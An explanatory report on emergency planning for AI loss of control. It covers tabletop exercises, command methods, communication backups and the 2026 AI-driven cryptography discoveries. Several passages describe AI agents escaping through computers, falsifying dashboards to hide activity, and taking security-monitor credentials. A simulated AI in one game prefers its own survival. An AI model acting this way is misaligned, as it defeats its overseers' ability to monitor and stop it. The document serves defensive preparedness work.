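RAND's exercises are the best documented. In the rogue-AI scenario, players advise the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They do not know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents did it and are spreading through computers around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs.

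The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help to contain it. A government could hardly do both at once, so the players asked for a faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

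Players in every run wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but did not know whether anyone could. In one run, someone pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so the government would need another way to give orders. Players also asked for backup systems for food, finance and health care.

These findings are plausible, but they only record what players asked for, and nobody tested whether the requested tools would work. For example, some players suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons, but Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, judged them unreliable in a separate study. The mix of players also matters, since 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials and 15 were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues suggest giving later players a draft playbook to criticise, which would be a much stricter test.

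RAND has used the same format for other emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much against a natural virus. In a third scenario, from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the advice depended on how much time the players thought they had.

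Two smaller exercises in spring 2025 showed how little was ready. In Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One player, quoted in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day-long exercise on AI scenarios. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately.

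### Government exercises in 2026

The most informative government exercises published this year took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed the company that made it. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, so pressuring the first company no longer solved the problem.

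The officials spent time debating whether they were in a crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends thresholds that governments agree on in advance and independent experts who can assess a model. A threshold is one of the easier fixes, and in a year anyone could ask the three governments whether they have adopted one.

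Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, hosted a "cyber surprise" exercise with RAND in May 2026. Officials from six federal agencies attended, along with congressional staff and leaders of AI companies. The US Army has also held an exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. Breaking Defense reports that in the scenario, set in 2027, an enemy used AI to attack military networks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. An army adviser wondered afterwards whether people should leave more to machines in wartime than in peacetime. An army needs to settle this before a war starts, because people would be too slow to decide during one.

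RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of AI simulations for officials, companies and academics. But in the exercises described above, participants held discussions or played games, and nobody had to find and stop a running model.

### Games about the longer future

Some AI games cover years instead of a crisis of a few days. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies competing to build very powerful AI. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, in secret if they like, and a facilitator decides what happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that teams usually stole one another's models or research secrets, governments reacted late, and good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

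The 43 games are weaker evidence than 43 separate experiments would be, because the same three people helped to design the game, ran it and interpreted it. They had written reports for only 17 of the games. They also built the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments are slow is partly an assumption. The result about theft may be more useful. Players who had neglected security were often surprised to learn late in the game that a rival had taken their work, and a real developer can check its own security without believing anything else about the game.

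The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a similar exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Adler describes a session with a dozen players, in which each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and dice determined that it would put its own survival before what was right for humanity.

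Adler points out that a person cannot plan as a superintelligent machine would. The exercise also cannot confirm the forecast, because progress in the game follows the forecast's timetable and about 25 earlier exercises helped shape the forecast. The exercise may still be good practice for people who expect to have months to make a decision but might have only days.

### Companies rehearse the aftermath

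Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expect the public and politicians to turn on the industry, and they want to influence the laws Congress would then pursue.

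OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The preparation Curi describes is mainly political. It includes looking for worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress. This has some use, because a legislature that first learns about AI during a panic may pass a bad law, but it does nothing to restore a town's water. The companies may well rehearse shutdowns too, as OpenAI hints in its reply. The easiest way for them to show it would be to publish how long the last rehearsal took.

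### Do exercises improve the real response?

Researchers know little about what exercises reveal or whether their lessons are used, and most of the evidence comes from health care. In 2004, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of hospital training, most of them about disaster drills. The drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed communication problems, but the studies were too weak for firm conclusions. In *The Effectiveness of Disaster Training for Health Care Workers* (2008), Williams, Nocera and Casteel judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether training improved knowledge and skills. A later review by Skryabina and colleagues, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), was more encouraging. Participants tended to report more knowledge and confidence, and exercises revealed gaps in plans, but there was much less evidence about how the same people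 performed in real emergencies.

The usual measure of an exercise's success is a questionnaire at the end of the day. It can show that people enjoyed the exercise and feel readier, but an unrealistically easy exercise could produce the same answers. Comparing hospitals that run exercises often with those that don't is not much better, since a well-run hospital is likely to run more exercises and to cope better for other reasons. Disasters are too rare and too different from one another for simple before-and-after comparisons.

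A cloud company with many data centres could run a fairer test. It could hold a shutdown drill at a randomly chosen half of them, then six months later send all of them an unannounced practice order to isolate a particular machine. If the trained sites took 20 minutes on average to isolate the right machine and the others took 45, that would be evidence that the drill helped. The test still wouldn't show how well staff would respond to a hostile AI.

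I would therefore rely on exercises to find particular faults, but not to certify that an organisation is ready, since an exercise may succeed only because the organisers made it too easy.

### A sample exercise with three surprises

The following exercise is for an AI developer, a cloud company, a hospital and a government duty officer. It runs for four hours on a Saturday evening, with people at home or on their normal shifts. Most of it is discussion, but the players make real phone calls and revoke the passwords of a real test agent. The hospital works with old, anonymous scans, so no patient is at risk.

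At eight o'clock, the cloud company tells the developer that someone is renting machines through the developer's account, and nobody seems to have ordered them. The developer's coding agents have access to that account. They run on the same model the hospital uses to pick out urgent scans.

**The decision-maker is unreachable.** At 8:20, the players need the executive who can withdraw the model from customers, but the organisers have asked her to ignore her phone all evening. This tests whether her deputy knows that he may act and is willing to. If he waits, the organisers should ask him why. The plan may be unclear, or he may understand it but fear her reaction on Monday, in which case rewording the plan would not help.

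**The monitoring data may be false.** At nine, the developer's dashboard shows that every agent has stopped, but the cloud company's bill is still rising. Either the agents have altered the records, or the bill is running an hour late. The organisers toss a coin beforehand to decide which is true, so that players don't learn from repeated exercises to assume the dashboard is always wrong. Good players don't wait to find out before they cut the rented machines off from the network, keep the disks, and look for another record that the agents could not have altered.

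**The shutdown breaks a hospital service.** At ten, after the players have withdrawn the model, the hospital calls. It has 60 unsorted scans and one doctor, who needs five minutes for each. Reading them all will take her five hours, and she may reach the patient with bleeding in the brain last. Two more doctors would cut this to 100 minutes. The surprise tests whether the hospital can call them in, whether the developer knew that a hospital depended on the model, and whether someone under pressure switches the full model back on before it is safe.

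The organisers need to let players' decisions change the scenario, because players who avoid a disaster and then see the script force it on them learn that their decisions don't matter. If the players sensibly pause only the coding agents, the hospital should keep its model, and the organisers can ask what would have happened if a pause had not been enough.

### Owners and deadlines

Before anyone leaves, the players should agree on the few findings that matter most. Each needs one owner with the authority to fix it, a deadline, and a way to prove that the repair works. The results might look like this:

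| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy did not know that he could withdraw the model | Developer's head of security | One week | The deputy completes a surprise drill at a weekend |
| Billing records reach the security team an hour late | Developer's head of infrastructure | One month | The team spots an unexplained test machine within 15 minutes |
| The hospital had one doctor available and no manual way to pick out urgent scans | Hospital's medical director | Two months | The hospital works for an hour without the model |

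A test showing that a fix works matters more than the owner's report that it is done, because an owner can honestly tick off "we have clarified the deputy's role" after sending an email that the deputy never read. Somebody outside the owner's team should therefore watch the test and close the item. If the item is still open at the deadline, it should go to the company's board or the hospital's chief executive, who can either provide what is missing or accept the risk in writing.

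The organisers should also set aside money before the exercise for fixing the problems it finds, while nobody knows whose budget will suffer. The $15,000 FEMA lacked was tiny compared with the cost of Katrina, but it was nobody's priority at the time. Some fixes will take months even with money, so they need a stopgap. For example, the developer could run the scan service on a separate account with no agents until the hospital has its extra doctors.

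The next exercise should include the same three faults in a different scenario. If the executive is again unreachable and the deputy acts within minutes, the fix has probably worked. But staff change jobs, and a new deputy may never have heard of the first exercise.

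## How can a plan stay useful when the emergency fits no scenario?

Exercises reveal faults in plans for emergencies that somebody has imagined. Sociologists have spent more than sixty years studying how people cope with emergencies that nobody imagined. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, early leaders of the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, sent teams to hundreds of disasters. They concluded that planning is a continuing process and that the written plan is only one of its products. People who plan together learn who does what, whom to trust and what the other organisations lack, and they keep this knowledge when the written plan turns out to be wrong.

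Dynes also criticised planners who copied the army. They assumed that a disaster brings chaos and that a strong commander must restore order, but he had found that most people keep functioning and help one another. He wanted plans that made it easier for people to solve problems together. Solving problems together is harder in an AI emergency, because the people who need to cooperate may be strangers at companies in different countries.

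### What New York had prepared and what it invented

On 11 September 2001, New York's emergency operations centre was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. Within about three days they were running a larger centre on Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who observed the response, described how this happened in *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003).

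Much of what looked like improvisation rested on earlier work. The agencies knew one another from exercises and real emergencies, and they roughly copied the layout of the lost centre. The city already had use of the pier because it had planned an exercise there for 12 September on handing out medicine after a biological attack. Hunter College had a copy of the city's digital map. People did improvise the move itself, a mapping service for crews at the ruins, and a badge system that they had to change repeatedly. Ferries, tugs and private boats also carried several hundred thousand people out of Lower Manhattan, although nobody had planned such an evacuation.

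New York was also a rich city with experienced staff, and the pier was a lucky coincidence. The city had no equipped backup site and had put its emergency operations centre in a complex that terrorists bombed in 1993, so its staff were improvising partly to make up for an avoidable mistake. Some improvisation also made things worse, as when many firefighters went to the towers without orders and commanders lost track of who was inside.

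An AI developer could find a new meeting room in an hour, but it could not produce a list of its running models if the only copy was on a server that AI agents had taken over.

### Command that grows with the emergency

Fire agencies in California developed the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies had used different terms and chains of command. It works as follows:

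1. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and does every job herself.
2. As the work grows, she hands parts of it to sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and opens only the sections she needs.
3. Nobody supervises more than about seven people. If a group gets larger, it splits.
4. The commander sets objectives for a fixed period, often 12 hours, and then revises them.
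5. Command passes to someone else only after a briefing, and everyone hears about the change. If several organisations have legal responsibility, their representatives share command and issue one set of objectives.

None of these steps is specific to fire, so software companies have been able to adapt the system for outages. In an AI emergency, the engineer on duty might pause the agents, then ask one colleague to trace the running copies and another to contact the cloud operators. The system also allows for technical specialists, and a developer's plan should require one who understands how the model behaves, because OpenAI's responders apparently lacked that knowledge when they restarted the tests in July.

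The evidence for the Incident Command System is mixed. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied a Californian fire department and found that the system's fixed structure helped crews improvise safely. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006) found that it worked best among responders who had trained together, and less well with outsiders. An AI developer therefore can't expect a foreign data centre it has never trained with to fit into its command structure on the first night of an emergency.

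### Orders that state the aim

The Prussian army of the nineteenth century taught officers to act on the purpose of an order when its details no longer made sense. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder was the best-known advocate of this method, which armies now call mission command. The commander states the purpose, the result she wants and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the means. He explains the order back to her so that she can correct any misunderstanding. He may change his methods without asking, as long as he reports what he has done.

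Suppose a developer's agents have escaped through a shared package server. The order "Close the hole in the package server" gives staff a means but not the aim, so they can obey it perfectly while the agents find another hole. OpenAI's staff did roughly this in early July. An order that states the aim might read: "No agent may reach an outside machine until we understand how they got out. Cut any connection you need to. Delete nothing, and call the hospital before you interrupt its service." Staff following that order would have to check for other routes out before restarting the test.

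The method depends on competent people who trust their superiors not to punish a reasonable mistake. It is also a poor way to instruct AI agents helping with the response. An agent that had a goal and could choose any means to reach it caused the trouble in July, so agents should get narrow tasks and a short list of permitted actions.

### Writing down what everyone takes for granted

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the main assumption behind the army's plans was collapsing. Planners list a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change substantially if they failed) and vulnerable (they could fail during the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they choose a signpost (an early sign of failure), a shaping action to keep the assumption true, and a hedging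 action in case it fails anyway.

A loss-of-control plan might produce a list like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can stop an agent by closing its accounts | An open-weight model matches the agent's abilities | Protect the weights better | Agree with cloud operators on how to isolate machines |
| Monitors can follow an agent's written reasoning | Agents solve hard tasks while writing little down | Prefer models whose reasoning people can check | Set network limits that work without any monitor |
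| A digital signature proves that a shutdown order is genuine | Researchers weaken the signature method | Move to newer signatures | Ring back on a number from a printed list |
| The danger comes from what an AI does, not from what people learn from it | Models make discoveries that attackers could use | Limit who may run such research | Set up a confidential channel for reporting them |

Listing a plan's assumptions takes a few hours. If the FAA and NORAD had done this for their hijacking protocol, they might have written down the assumption that hijackers would not try to make the aircraft disappear. The 9/11 Commission's staff had to reconstruct that assumption afterwards. The method's weakness is that people rarely notice their deepest assumptions. Outsiders can help find them, especially outsiders who want the plan to fail.

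### Deciding in advance when to change course

Flood planners often don't know how fast the sea will rise, and building for the worst case at once would waste a lot of money if it never came. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) set out a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate and which measures could replace it. They map the possible sequences, choose a first measure that keeps good options open, and watch for the point when they must prepare the next one. London's plan for the Thames estuary works similarly. In 2023, the Environment Agency brought forward by 15 years the date for raising some of the defences.

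The decision to switch has to come well before the old measure fails, because its replacement takes time to build. Suppose a developer's staff can investigate 200 alerts a day. They now receive 50, and the number doubles every four months, so they will reach their limit in eight months. An automatic system for pausing agents would take six months to build and test, so the developer has to start in two months, when there are about 71 alerts a day and the staff still seem to be coping easily. If the number doubles every three months instead, they will reach their limit in six months, and the work has to start today.

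AI is harder to plan for than the sea because a new model can change the trend overnight. The developer could also decide again whenever a more capable model is released, regardless of the number of alerts.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Encryption and digital signatures protect web traffic, payments and software updates. Most rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems that should be too hard for quantum computers as well.

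In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

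This surprised anyone whose plan was about escaping agents. As far as the public knows, no model broke a rule and nobody lost control. It may not have been an emergency either, since the NSA and two other US agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". But officials and companies still had to decide quickly whom to tell, who could see the findings, and whether the research should continue.

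The first public explanations were confusing. Rumours were spreading by the last weekend of November. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum standards use. On Wednesday, the US agencies warned about discoveries affecting cryptography in use, without naming the algorithms. Many people naturally connected the two. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not confirm that they were separate until Thursday (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC's technology chief called the unpublished discovery new and valid, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

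By Saturday, the companies and the White House were issuing coordinated statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion, during which cryptocurrencies fell sharply. One US official added that people did not have to hoard food.

Officials had good reason not to name the algorithms, since that would tell attackers where to look. But the NSA gave some of this information away in guidance that told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects this and other guesses, and fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too fast, without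 the years of testing that preceded the year 2000. In the summer, officials could have prepared a holding statement that explained what was safe, what to replace first and when they would say more.

Outside experts had a role, but it was unclear how large. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that 21 cryptographers had set up a review group by 29 November. They had not published rules for choosing cases or releasing results, and it was unclear whether they had any formal authority. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic showed them its lattice results before publication. Whether they also saw the secret findings is not public, and Soghoian believes the people who know are sworn to secrecy. A plan could have named a small group of reviewers beforehand and agreed with them what they could tell the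 public.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause further research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes such accounts. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

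Both sides have a point, and a pause need not cover all the work. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They could continue far enough to learn which algorithms need replacing. Using that much computing power to build a working attack could be a separate decision, and a plan should specify who makes it. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so neither should decide alone.

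### What would carry over from a loss-of-control plan?

Some parts of a plan for escaped agents would have been useful in this case with hardly any change, and others would have been useless.

| Part of the plan | Use in the cryptography case |
|---|---|
| Confidential contacts between developers and government | Carries over |
| Extra protection for weights and internal access | Carries over, and must also cover researchers' notes and results |
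| Decision rights | Carry over in part: a right to pause a test does not settle who may publish a result |
| Public communication | Carries over in part: a warning can help attackers |
| Alarms for agents that break rules | No use when a model does what its researchers ask |
| Shutting down the model | Little use once people know the result, or if another developer can find it |
| Restarting after an all-clear | Replaced by a migration that takes years |

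Gruetzemacher bases containment on what an AI needs to keep running, including data centres, networks and electricity. A mathematical weakness does not depend on any of these, so switching off the model that found it does not remove it.

His work on resilience carries over much better, though the discoveries also expose a weak point in it. He suggests, among other things, hardware that lets autonomous systems act only with cryptographic authorisation. If an AI could forge that authorisation, the safeguard would fail when people most needed it. Planners should therefore check which signatures their shutdown orders depend on, even if they consider cryptography someone else's responsibility.

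The most useful preparation was for a different threat, quantum computers. Governments had spent years on it, so replacement algorithms already existed when AI found weaknesses in the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards do not share those weaknesses. An executive order of June 2026 had also set deadlines, which Matishak and Martin give as 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. In December, officials could therefore speed up an existing migration instead of inventing one. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

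This was partly luck, because if the serious weakness had been in the lattice methods, the replacement itself would have been the problem. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore advises organisations to make agility, the ability to swap algorithms without rebuilding the system, part of their migration. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise calls agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

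An early signpost also appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. But a planner who had written down the assumption "AI will not find serious weaknesses in cryptography soon" would have had four months to prepare.

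### When to revise the plan

Among the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list is a set of safeguards that no longer matches what the model can do. Their remedy is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. Nobody can check that continuously, but a developer can check it whenever something important changes:

- Before a new model gets access to tools, or an existing agent gets new permissions, the plan's owner reviews the load-bearing assumptions and times the first response step again.
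- When a test reveals a new dangerous ability, the owner reviews the triggers and how long each response takes to prepare.
- After an incident at any developer, staff work out within two weeks whether their own plan would have caught it.
- When a deputy, supplier or telephone number changes, somebody corrects the contact list the same day.
- If none of this happens for three months, staff read the whole plan and run a drill.

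The first rule matters most because the developer controls the timing and can withhold the agent's new permissions until the review is finished. But someone needs to be responsible for the rule. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents describe many technical controls, such as lists of permitted commands, without naming who writes the rules those controls enforce. As a result, there may be no one responsible for the combined effect of many small exceptions.

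Staff cannot remember a plan that changes every week, so the commander's role, the emergency number and the first few steps should rarely change. Contact details, technical instructions and lists of models can change often if they are in separate appendices, each with the date of its last change at the top.

### Telephones and tools that still work

Responders may lose the system they use to communicate. In July 2022, a faulty update took down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, for about a day. Many of its engineers relied on Rogers for their own phone and internet service, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers took roughly 14 hours to find the cause.

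In an AI emergency, the usual communication channel might still work but no longer be private. Agents that can read a company's chat system could learn which password the staff plan to revoke next. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Developers should keep a second channel with a different provider, separate accounts and no connected AI assistant. The people who need it should have the contact numbers on paper. AI can also imitate voices, so anyone who receives a drastic order by phone should call back on a listed number or ask for a phrase agreed in person.

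Defenders need spare tools for a similar reason. An industry letter of August 2026, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), predicted that attacks using AI would become more numerous and more complicated, and argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Defenders who rely more on AI lose more when a developer withdraws the model they use. Hugging Face found a substitute during its emergency in July, but a team in a faster emergency might not have time to look for one.

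The substitute model should come from a different family of models. Nobody should ask a suspect model to investigate its own copies, because it may share their aims or blind spots. Staff also need ordinary programs for searching logs, and enough practice to use them without an AI assistant. Small companies could share a backup system if they don't all expect to use it at the same time.

### Is a flexible plan an empty one?

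Telling officials to "adapt as necessary" can be an excuse for not planning. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy was flexible only in this sense. Vague plans also protect their authors, because if a plan allows every decision, nobody can show afterwards that an official broke it.

A plan can stay useful in an unforeseen emergency if it fixes the roles, authority and limits but leaves the tactics open. It should state who is in command, what she may order and for how long, what she may never do, and when she must make a first decision. It can let her choose which connection to cut first. A draft is empty if it forbids no action and nobody would be at fault under it for doing nothing.

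Pilots work in much this way. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. The checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at cruising altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. But they knew their roles, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over the flying while the first officer worked through the checklist. Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit much earlier than its place in the checklist, which kept the electrical systems running. He landed on the Hudson, and all 155 people on board survived.

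Discretion makes accountability harder, because a reviewer has to judge whether a choice was reasonable, not just whether someone followed a step. A log helps, so in an AI emergency one person should record each important decision, the time, what the commander knew and why she chose it. The log should be on paper or on a machine that the AI agents cannot reach. Investigators can then judge her by what she knew at the time, and the next commander can see what she has already tried.

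Fixed steps are still better for familiar tasks that people must do quickly, such as revoking a password or preserving a disk. They are also better for inexperienced staff, who may freeze if their only instruction is to use their judgement.

The limits can be wrong too, as the Boston controllers found on 11 September when they had to skip the hijacking protocol. A plan should therefore let the commander break a limit in an extreme case, provided she immediately tells a named superior and records her reasons.
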